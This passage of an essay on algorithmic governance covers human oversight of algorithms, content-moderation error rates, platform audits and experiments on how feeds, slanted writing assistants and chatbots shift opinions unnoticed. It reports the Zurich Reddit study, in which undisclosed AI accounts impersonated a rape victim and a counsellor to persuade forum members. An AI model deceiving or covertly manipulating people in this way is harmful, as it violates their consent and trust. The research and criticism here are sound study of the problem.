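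Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, citing experiments and studies of police and judges. The second objection is that the policies make poor systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the score is supposed to improve sentencing, which it can't do without changing some sentences.

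Having a human in the process also gives leaders someone to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the software companies more responsible because they chose to put it into use.

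Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would examine how far the decision needs human judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it planned to rely on human overseers, it would have to show by experiment that they could do the job, ideally testing laypeople first and then the staff concerned. After launch, it would track when they overrode the software. The agency would also have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

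Green explicitly rejects letting algorithms run on their own, although Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, reads Green as wanting to abandon human oversight. Their proposals are similar. Walter, writing about the draft AI Act, wanted compulsory tests comparing results with and without human intervention, and would stop relying on human oversight wherever it failed to prevent harm.

The platform that suspended the baker in Ghent could run such a test. Suppose it gives its reviewers 1,000 suspensions, of which experts have found 100 to be wrong. The reviewers restore 60 of those 100 accounts, but also 90 of the 900 that deserved suspension. That leaves 40 wrongful suspensions and 90 wrongful restorations, or 130 mistakes, compared with 100 without review. Review may still be worth having, since losing a livelihood is worse than having another spam account on the platform. But if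 the company called review a safeguard, it would also have to admit that review increased the total number of mistakes.

Green's proposal transfers only partly to platforms. A court can sentence people without a risk score, but a large platform can't rank or moderate everything by hand, so banning the algorithm is rarely an option. Platforms also have no equivalent of a city council, and a regulator or auditor in that role would have less democratic authority. Green's demand for evidence does transfer well, as does his rule about blame. Under that rule, operators can still be blamed, but how much depends on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the task. The moderator who had 20 seconds and only half understood the dialect therefore deserves very little blame.

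### Judging moderation by its error rates

Douek (2022) applies similar reasoning to moderation in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, arguing that the decisions that matter most come before moderators judge a post, when the company designs its software, sets its thresholds and decides who may overrule whom. Many people instead imagine moderation as a court system, in which the company writes laws, moderators judge each post and users appeal. Douek argues that this picture leads lawmakers to give users ever more rights of appeal, which amounts to "accountability theatre".

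Part of the argument is that platforms make too many decisions to get them all right. Douek estimated that Facebook had made about 300,000 removal decisions during the conversation with Hendrix. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) therefore describes a shift from treating each post as a right that trumps everything else to balancing interests across the whole system. The company has to decide which errors it would rather make. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and also took down posts by volunteers who were sewing them. A looser rule would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeits.

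In a hypothetical example, a filter checks a set of posts, 1,350 of which are harmful, and the company can choose to remove posts when the model is 95% sure they are harmful or when it is 90% sure.

| Invented example | Remove at 95% | Remove at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 950 | 1,250 |
| Harmful posts missed | 400 | 100 |
| Innocent posts removed | 50 | 150 |
| Total errors | 450 | 250 |

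The lower threshold makes fewer errors overall but removes three times as many innocent posts. That is probably a good trade-off for images of child abuse and a bad one for satire. It may be a very bad one for violent footage from Ukraine, which prosecutors may need as evidence of war crimes.

Appeals reveal these errors unevenly. In one quarterly report, Meta's Oversight Board counted 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. People care more about their own posts, so the gap is no reason, as Douek says, to think that Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. A company that learned only from appeals would hear far more about the innocent posts it removed than about the harmful ones it missed.

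Douek also doubts the value of letting users complain for six months, as the DSA does, because by then events have moved on. That is persuasive for a post about last week's football, but much less so for the baker, whose suspended account still matters to her six months later.

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek, Klonick (2023) agrees that appeals often come too late and offer too little. But Klonick, a legal scholar who had studied platforms' moderation systems from the inside, objects to treating individual rights and systemic reform as alternatives, because appeals are part of the moderation system. Klonick also expects annual plans and audits to become theatre too, citing research on factories where closer observation led workers to hide what they were doing. Douek concedes that an individual error may be an early warning of a wider failure, so the two positions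 are compatible. The baker needs her account back, and the company should also find out how often its filter has mistaken other cakes for weapons.

### What outsiders would examine

Institutional oversight means checks by regulators, auditors, courts or public bodies on the system and the organisation that runs it. According to the Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale, Starting with Israel and Palestine*, Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviewed a case about Israel and Palestine and recommended an independent examination of whether Facebook's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including its automation, was free of bias. Mnemonic, an organisation that documents human rights violations, had wanted a full public audit. Either examination would have to compare thousands of decisions in both languages.

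A broader examination of a platform might look like this.

| Subject | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | What does the score reward, and what did the company know when it chose the weights? | Results of internal tests, including versions it rejected |
| Effects on particular groups | How often does the feed recommend self-harm videos to 15-year-olds? | Viewing records by age, and test accounts |
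| Moderation errors | How many innocent posts does the software remove in each language, and how many harmful ones does it miss? | Random samples that independent experts check |
| Human review | Do reviewers make the results better or worse? | Trials on cases with known answers |
| Internal pressure | Can lobbyists or the staff responsible for growth overrule moderators? | Records of who changed a decision, and why |
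| Outside pressure | Which removals follow requests from governments or fact-checkers? | The requests and what the company did about them |

The samples have to be random because of the bias in appeals, and must include posts the software left alone. The question about internal pressure comes from Douek, who cites reports that other departments at Facebook interfered in moderators' decisions. Douek would separate moderators from those departments, as the law separates departments in banks. This could prevent many biased decisions that appeals might otherwise correct one at a time, after the event.

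### Paternalism, personal blame and trust in regulators

Asking a company to justify its default settings takes nothing away from users, because the company has already chosen those settings for them. A prompt that users can dismiss takes nothing away from them either. People who want to leave protection to users will find much of this paternalistic, since a nurse who wants to watch videos until two in the morning has not asked a company or a regulator to look after her sleep. But much of what the table covers is harm that nobody chooses, such as a wrongful suspension or a biased job advertisement, so preventing it does not mean protecting users from themselves.

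Some measures would still be paternalistic towards adults, such as a rule that removed autoplay for everyone with no way to turn it back on. Such a rule is easy to defend for children but much harder to defend for adults such as the nurse. Placing primary responsibility on the company does not require such a rule, but it may tempt cautious companies to impose similar restrictions, because a company that answers for harm has little reason to value a user's freedom to take risks.

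Holding a company responsible for its algorithm does not make users less responsible for their own actions, though some critics worry that it excuses them. If someone posts a woman's home address so that people will harass her, twelve followers may see the post before the ranking system shows it to 40,000 people. The person who posted the address is fully responsible for posting it, and the company is responsible for spreading it. Similarly, a drunk driver is still guilty if the road was badly designed, and the road still needs fixing. The critics' objection is valid against anyone who joins in the harassment and then claims that the algorithm made them do it.

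Distrust of regulators is harder to answer. Douek wants an agency to oversee the quality of moderation but admits that people disagree deeply about what quality means. Klonick replies that few things could be worse for democracy than letting a government agency enforce an undefined standard on its citizens' speech. The danger is greater because automated decisions made before anyone sees a post are the least visible part of moderation. People can at least dispute a government's order to delete an article, but if the government quietly persuades a platform to lower its threshold for removing posts, thousands may disappear without anyone knowing why. Douek describes how Chinese censors suppressed discussion of the tennis player Peng Shuai by removing all mentions of tennis.

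Douek would limit what the agency may ask. Douek believes the US Constitution would not let the government prescribe error rates or tell platforms which kind of error to prefer. An agency could more safely check whether a platform enforces its own rules effectively, but a platform with terrible rules could pass that test. The DSA goes further by requiring companies to reduce risks to society, which makes Douek uneasy because people disagree about how dangerous particular speech is.

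Green's work offers another reason for caution, because the organisations it describes misusing algorithms were public authorities. A regulator's demands therefore need the same scrutiny as a company's design choices. At a minimum, regulators should make their requests to platforms in public, courts should be able to overturn those requests, and independent researchers should have enough data to contradict both the regulator and the company.

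## Do these systems influence people without their noticing?

People who say that algorithms manipulate users are usually claiming that a system changes what people think or feel, that people don't notice the change, and that it harms them or violates their rights. Any of these claims can be true without the others. A feed might change a man's mind about a new tax without his noticing and leave him better informed. A platform's owner might secretly try to sway an election and fail, and many voters would still feel wronged.

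Experiments can show an effect fairly directly by randomly assigning people to different feeds or chatbots and comparing them afterwards. It is harder to show that people were unaware of the effect, because researchers have to ask participants what they noticed, and researchers often don't ask. Whether an effect is harmful depends partly on values, and whether it violates a right also depends on how the law distinguishes persuasion from manipulation.

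### Early experiments on Facebook and Instagram

In 2014 Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published an experiment in which Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of several hundred thousand users. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, while people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The change was tiny, and counting words is a rough way to measure how someone feels. Facebook had not told these users about the experiment, which caused an outcry when the results appeared.

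A much larger project followed during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed instead of the ranked one. The results came out in 2023. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change reduced people's use of the platforms and substantially altered the political content they saw, but the academics detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

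The Meta study is good evidence that switching off the ranking for a few months does little to an adult's politics, but weaker evidence that ranking never mattered. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that the study could not capture how ranking changes what people post. If angry posts do well, people may write more of them, and those posts then appear in newest-first feeds too.

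### Ranking and political hostility on X

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet. Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that puts the average ranked tweet above about 68% of the newest-first ones. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to political opponents, and they left users feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

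Users said they wanted the tweets the algorithm ranked only slightly more than the newest-first ones, and for political tweets they wanted the ranked ones less. Platforms often reply that the algorithm gives people what they want, but for political tweets that was false. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. Hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

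The audit measured reactions immediately after each tweet, which may have faded within an hour. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants agreed to install a browser extension that re-sorted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three normal days, the extension spent a week either moving flagged posts far down the feed or adding extra ones. Control groups kept their usual feeds. The researchers surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended. Their 2024 preprint,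 *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method at length.

Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer towards supporters of the other party than their control group did, on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 points colder than theirs. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were responsible. Less exposure also lowered anger by about five points and sadness by about four while people were scrolling, though there was no lasting change in emotions in the survey afterwards.

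Stanford University (2025) compares the two-point shift to about three years of change in the US population's attitudes. The comparison conveys the size of the shift but is easy to misread as a forecast. The effect could not keep growing by two points a week, because it would exceed the whole 100-point scale within a year.

When asked whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that Piccardi and colleagues had not made. Most participants were therefore unaware that their feed had been altered, even though their feelings changed on average. However, they knew they were in a study, and they were asked about the extension, not whether their feelings had changed.

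### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move, so their experiment does not show what X's own ranking does. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned paid American users to either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

The result depended on which feed people had been using. About a quarter had been using the newest-first feed. Among them, those who switched to the ranked feed ended up more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the questions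 on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. People who switched from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed showed no significant change. Neither switch affected party loyalty or feelings towards the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer by news organisations. Some people new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they later turned the ranking off. That may be why the Meta study found no effect, since its participants were already using a ranked feed. The explanation would also fit a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether, and so lost the accounts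 they followed, became less polarised.

Another explanation is that people who had chosen the newest-first feed were already different. They were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

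None of this shows that anyone at X intended to make users more conservative. Earlier researchers found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment also does not test whether people are influenced without noticing, because participants knew which feed they were using.

### Writing assistants with a slant

A writing assistant adds words to the user's own text, unlike a feed, which selects other people's. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in one group that social media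 is good for society and in the other that it is bad.

People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of this was laziness, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But even those who took four to six minutes showed a clear shift, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help.

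Their opinions changed too. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few recognised the slant. When the assistant agreed with the participant, only 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. When it disagreed, 30% noticed, and more than half still called it balanced and reasonable. Only about a third of those it agreed with, and a fifth of those it disagreed with, thought it had influenced their argument. (These last comparisons are rough, because Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's original opinions only after the task.)

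The experiment tested what a strongly slanted assistant could do on a subject where few people have fixed views. An ordinary product might have a weaker slant. The survey followed within minutes, so it could not show whether any effect lasted.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two further experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The topics were harder this time and included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Again, attitudes moved towards the AI's position and most participants were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among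 people who did not accept the suggested text.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that users in effect write the biased view themselves, and that people tend to come to agree with what they have written. It also reports that suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, which is consistent with this explanation. But the views of people who rejected the suggested text also shifted, so reading and considering a suggestion must have some influence too.

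### Chatbots that argue

In conversation, a chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up. Hackenburg and Tappin, researchers at Oxford and the London School of Economics, and their co-authors tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting it well made it up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by 10 points, a 51% gain would make that about 15. Tailoring arguments with personal information, which many people fear chatbots will exploit, had a smaller effect than either training or prompting.

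People may also defer to a machine that offers no argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. When the two answers differed, participants changed their own 32.72% of the time. They knew the other answer came from an AI, so this kind of influence doesn't depend on hiding the source.

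All of these encounters were short. A companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, may talk to the same lonely person every night for months. A single session on a political issue is a poor guide to the effect of those conversations, which could well be larger or of a different kind.

### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were taking part. They ran the test on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

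*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft paper, describes a semi-automated process in which language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. For some posts, a model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted from an account that looked like any other member's.

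| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, using the author's inferred traits | 18% |
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
| AI, trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary members | 3% |

The 3% covers lazy comments as well as good ones, so it is a low standard. The draft's comparison with experienced members is more impressive, because comments based on inferred traits did better than about 98% of them. Profiling itself added hardly anything, as Hackenburg and Tappin also found.

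The figures have other weaknesses. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478 because it excluded posts that were later deleted. A delta shows that someone found an argument convincing at the time, but not whether their change of mind lasted. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), some accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter to support their arguments. Some of the persuasion may have come from this false testimony, which a human could also have invented.

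According to the draft, no member ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments. This is decent evidence that they didn't notice, though nobody asked them. Similarly, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that readers found undisclosed AI-altered posts as trustworthy as human ones.

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the importance of the subject justified doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also said that the setting was ethical because people there ask for arguments against their views.

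Members had asked for arguments from people, but the experiment used bots, including some that posed as rape victims. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared for the forum itself, since members may stop debating if they suspect they are talking to bots.

The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding. The team's instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The university later issued the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication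 because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the experiment violated "academic research and human rights norms" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

### What people fail to notice

People may not notice that an AI system is present, that its output is slanted, or that their own opinion has changed. They can notice one of these without the others. For example, a reader may know that software ranks their feed but not notice that the feed has become less hostile.

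| Research | When the effect was measured | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Straight after each tweet | Not tested |
| Piccardi and colleagues | During the week and the day after | Most noticed no change in their experience of X |
| Gauthier and colleagues | After about seven weeks | Not tested; they knew which feed they had |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Within minutes | Most missed both the slant and its influence on them |
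| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | After the writing task | Most were unaware of the bias |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | When the author awarded a delta | Nobody voiced a suspicion of AI |

The evidence that people don't notice the influence is strongest for writing assistants. For feeds, it rests mainly on one experiment, in which researchers, not the platform, changed the ranking. Awareness may also reduce the influence less than one would expect. Explaining the assistant's bias to participants, before or after they wrote, did not weaken its influence, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

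### Why small averages may matter

Most of these effects are small, but so are most effects in psychology. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* cites a review in which the typical published effect is a correlation of 0.13 to 0.19, and perhaps no more than 0.10 after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) On that scale, the favourable writing assistant's effect on opinions is about 0.11, and the effect of switching on X's algorithm is about 0.06.

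An average can also hide differences between people. A two-point average shift might mean that everyone moved by two points, or that one person in 20 moved by 40 points and the rest didn't move. The second would be far more worrying. Piccardi and colleagues looked for differences between groups, including the two parties, and found none, but a few individuals could still have reacted very strongly.

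Small effects can also matter when they reach many people. Rival campaigns push voters in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel out. But if millions of people write with the same assistant, its slant pushes them all the same way, possibly with no opposing influence. Those effects could build up or fade over time, and no experiment described here followed people for long enough to show which happens.

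### From influence to harm

Becoming more conservative or more liberal is not a harm. A Trump supporter, for example, could say that X's ranked feed showed people what the newspapers had left out. Gauthier and colleagues also measured well-being and found no significant effect. Colder feelings towards political opponents, anger and sadness are closer to harms, but Piccardi and colleagues found only modest changes in them, and the changes in anger and sadness were brief.

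These experiments are also a poor guide to the harms that worry parents most. Milli, Piccardi, Jakesch and their colleagues recruited only adults and studied politics, not self-harm videos. The 15-year-old whose feed fills with such videos may be in much greater danger than a two-point average suggests, or in less danger than her parents fear.

A violation of rights need not depend on the size of the effect. The Reddit experiment would have been just as deceptive if it had earned no deltas. The forum's members did not consent to AI replies and could not tell that they were receiving them, and both facts count towards manipulation under the factors Shaheed proposed. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues changed participants' feelings with their consent, so their experiment is hard to describe as a violation, even though most participants noticed nothing.

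### A study that could settle more

A better experiment would start with people who are new to a platform, because turning an algorithm off later may not reveal the effects it has already had. It would run for a year or more, and researchers would keep surveying participants after it ended. Participants would agree in advance that their feed or chatbot might change, without learning how or when. Piccardi and colleagues' experience suggests that this kind of consent need not spoil the results. Consent would have been harder to arrange on Reddit, but the Zurich team could have looked for volunteers willing to receive some replies from undisclosed AI accounts.

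To test awareness, researchers would ask everyone, including the control group, to guess what had changed. If 30% of people with a more hostile feed say it has become more hostile, and the same share of people with an unchanged feed say so too, then the first group has not really noticed the change. To test for harm, researchers would decide beforehand what counts as harm, such as lost sleep or money lost to a scam that a chatbot recommended. They would measure the average effect and also look for people who were badly affected.

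Researchers would also need to assign whole communities, not just individuals, to different rankings to find out whether people start writing angrier posts when angry posts do well. Outsiders with a browser extension can't do that. The platform could, but it has little reason to publish a result that embarrasses it, so such a study would probably need independent researchers with a legal right to access the data and publish whatever they found.

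## Can users protect themselves with warnings and settings?

Warnings can tell people about effects of a feed or a writing assistant that they may often miss, and settings can give them a way to stop those effects. Platforms already offer many such tools, and researchers have tested the main ones. Most protect people less than their names suggest, though a few work well for people who already know what they want.

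### Reading terms and giving consent

In a 2013 *Harvard Law Review* article, the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove set out the best-known critique of consent. Under what Solove calls "privacy self-management", companies tell people what they do with data, and people decide what to allow. Solove argued that people rarely read the notices and often misjudge what they do read. Even a perfectly careful reader would fail to protect themselves, because there are too many companies to keep track of and because harm often comes from combining data that seemed trivial when the person gave it. Someone who lets a pharmacy app, a map app and a bookshop each record a little data can't foresee that a fourth company will combine the records and infer a pregnancy.

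Users can't realistically be expected even to read every policy. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would need more than 200 hours a year. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy should have taken about half an hour to read, but 74% of the students skipped it and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Students could not skip the terms of service, but they spent an average of only 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed clauses such as one requiring users to give up their first-born child as payment.

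Cookie banners are a fairer test because they present a much shorter question. Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed 40 people different banners as they browsed. When the first screen had no button for refusing, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later screen. In a study of more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) estimated that fewer than 0.1% would agree to tracking by outside companies if every option started switched off.

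Both a high consent rate and the 0.1% are therefore poor evidence of what people think about tracking, since most people just want the banner to go away.

### Feedback buttons

YouTube lets viewers reject a recommendation, and in 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested whether this works. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. The button sent YouTube a different signal for each group of volunteers, and no signal for the control group. Mozilla then used a model to estimate how many later recommendations resembled the rejected video.

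| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that it designed its controls not to block whole topics or viewpoints, because blocking them could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable answer for politics but a bad one for a woman who has just had a miscarriage and wants no more videos about babies.

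A newer experiment found the buttons more effective. Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page but barely changed the suggestions beside each video. The two results are compatible, because Mozilla's volunteers pressed a button when something annoyed them, while the automated accounts pressed it systematically. A determined user can probably clean up a home page, but the researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% did not know the button existed.

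This means the 15-year-old whose feed has filled with self-harm videos has to reject them one by one when she is most inclined to watch.

### Time limits and reminders

In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. When the time is up, a teenager can enter a passcode and carry on. In the company's own test, the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. This figure became public in October 2024, when journalists at Kentucky Public Radio and NPR read passages that Kentucky had failed to black out properly in its lawsuit against TikTok. According to the same documents, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust in the company. TikTok said that the complaint took its documents out of context, but a reduction of a minute and a half seems small in any context. The European Commission has also taken the provisional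 view that TikTok's time tools are too easy to dismiss.

Letting people set their own limits works better. In a study of about 2,000 American adults by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022), those offered an app feature for setting their own daily limits in advance cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%, or 22 minutes a day, over 12 weeks, without being paid to use less. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, so the general public might respond less. But the comparison with TikTok suggests that the timing of the decision matters. Someone can decide in the morning how long to spend online that evening, whereas a prompt in the middle of a video requires self-control when it is weakest.

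In an August 2026 settlement with 29 US states, Meta also accepted a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, which they can change, according to Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet*. If teenagers need only a passcode to continue past the limit, TikTok's result suggests it may have little effect.

### Warnings about biased AI

In the autocomplete experiments, telling people that the writing assistant was biased did not protect their opinions. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for labels on persuasive text. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and told only some of them that an AI was the author. Nearly everyone who was told this believed it, but the arguments changed their views as much as they changed everyone else's.

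Warnings can work when they are more specific. Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with more than 14,000 people and found that fact-checkers' labels on false headlines reduced belief in them by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. These labels probably work better than a general warning about a biased assistant because they identify the claim to doubt. A general warning leaves users to find the bias themselves, which is hard when each sentence looks reasonable. An argument can also be one-sided without containing any false statements.

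### Why defaults matter

The default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. People tend to keep it because changing it takes effort, and some also read it as a recommendation or dislike giving up what they already have. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 experiments on defaults, in fields from organ donation to shopping, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. That average is large compared with the effects of feeds on political opinions, although the effects varied widely between studies.

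Default settings work because they take effect without people having to do anything. TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers was technically a default, but its prompt interrupted them and made them choose what to do, and one option was to continue.

Even people who change a default may find that the app changes it back, as happened on Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands. Meta offered the feed without profiling that the DSA requires, but users had trouble finding it and could not make the choice last. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued in the run-up to a national election, arguing that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

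On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken the DSA. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that the court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they reopened the app or moved to another section. The judge called the old design a prohibited dark pattern, according to El Especialito's *Meta acepta cronologías sin algoritmos en Países Bajos*. *Ineffective by design* (DSA Observatory, 2026), a legal analysis of the case, describes the problem as choice fatigue, in which people who have to keep repeating a choice eventually stop making it.

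Meta had two weeks to comply. It said this was technically impossible and asked for more time, and the appeal court gave it until 31 December, as reported in PONT Data&Privacy's *No immediate updating of Facebook and Instagram timelines for now*. Shortly before the appeal hearing, Bits of Freedom said Meta had dropped most of its case and was disputing only procedural points, such as whether the matter was urgent. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March 2026. Both rulings are preliminary. Meta maintains that it complies with the DSA and plans to contest the matter in full proceedings, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*.

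The order covers only Dutch users, and it protects a choice only after someone has made it. Enforcing it also took a lot of work. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) recounts how the group used Meta's apps for months, more than ever before, to check whether the company was obeying the court. An ordinary user who found the setting reversed would probably have blamed themselves.

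### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a regulation that would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the DFA and the EU KIDS Act, a September proposal concerning minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the DFA also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision. Consumer law would therefore apply even when users scroll without buying anything.

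Article 17 concerns services whose design encourages compulsive or excessive use, if the company intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds of feature that adults could switch off:

- autoplay and other continuous content without regular breaks, such as infinite scroll
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
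- rewards for using the service at set times or more often, such as daily streaks
- features that simulate a personal relationship, such as a chatbot that sends pleading messages when the user stays away.

Users could turn these off one at a time or all at once, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026). Minors would not have them.

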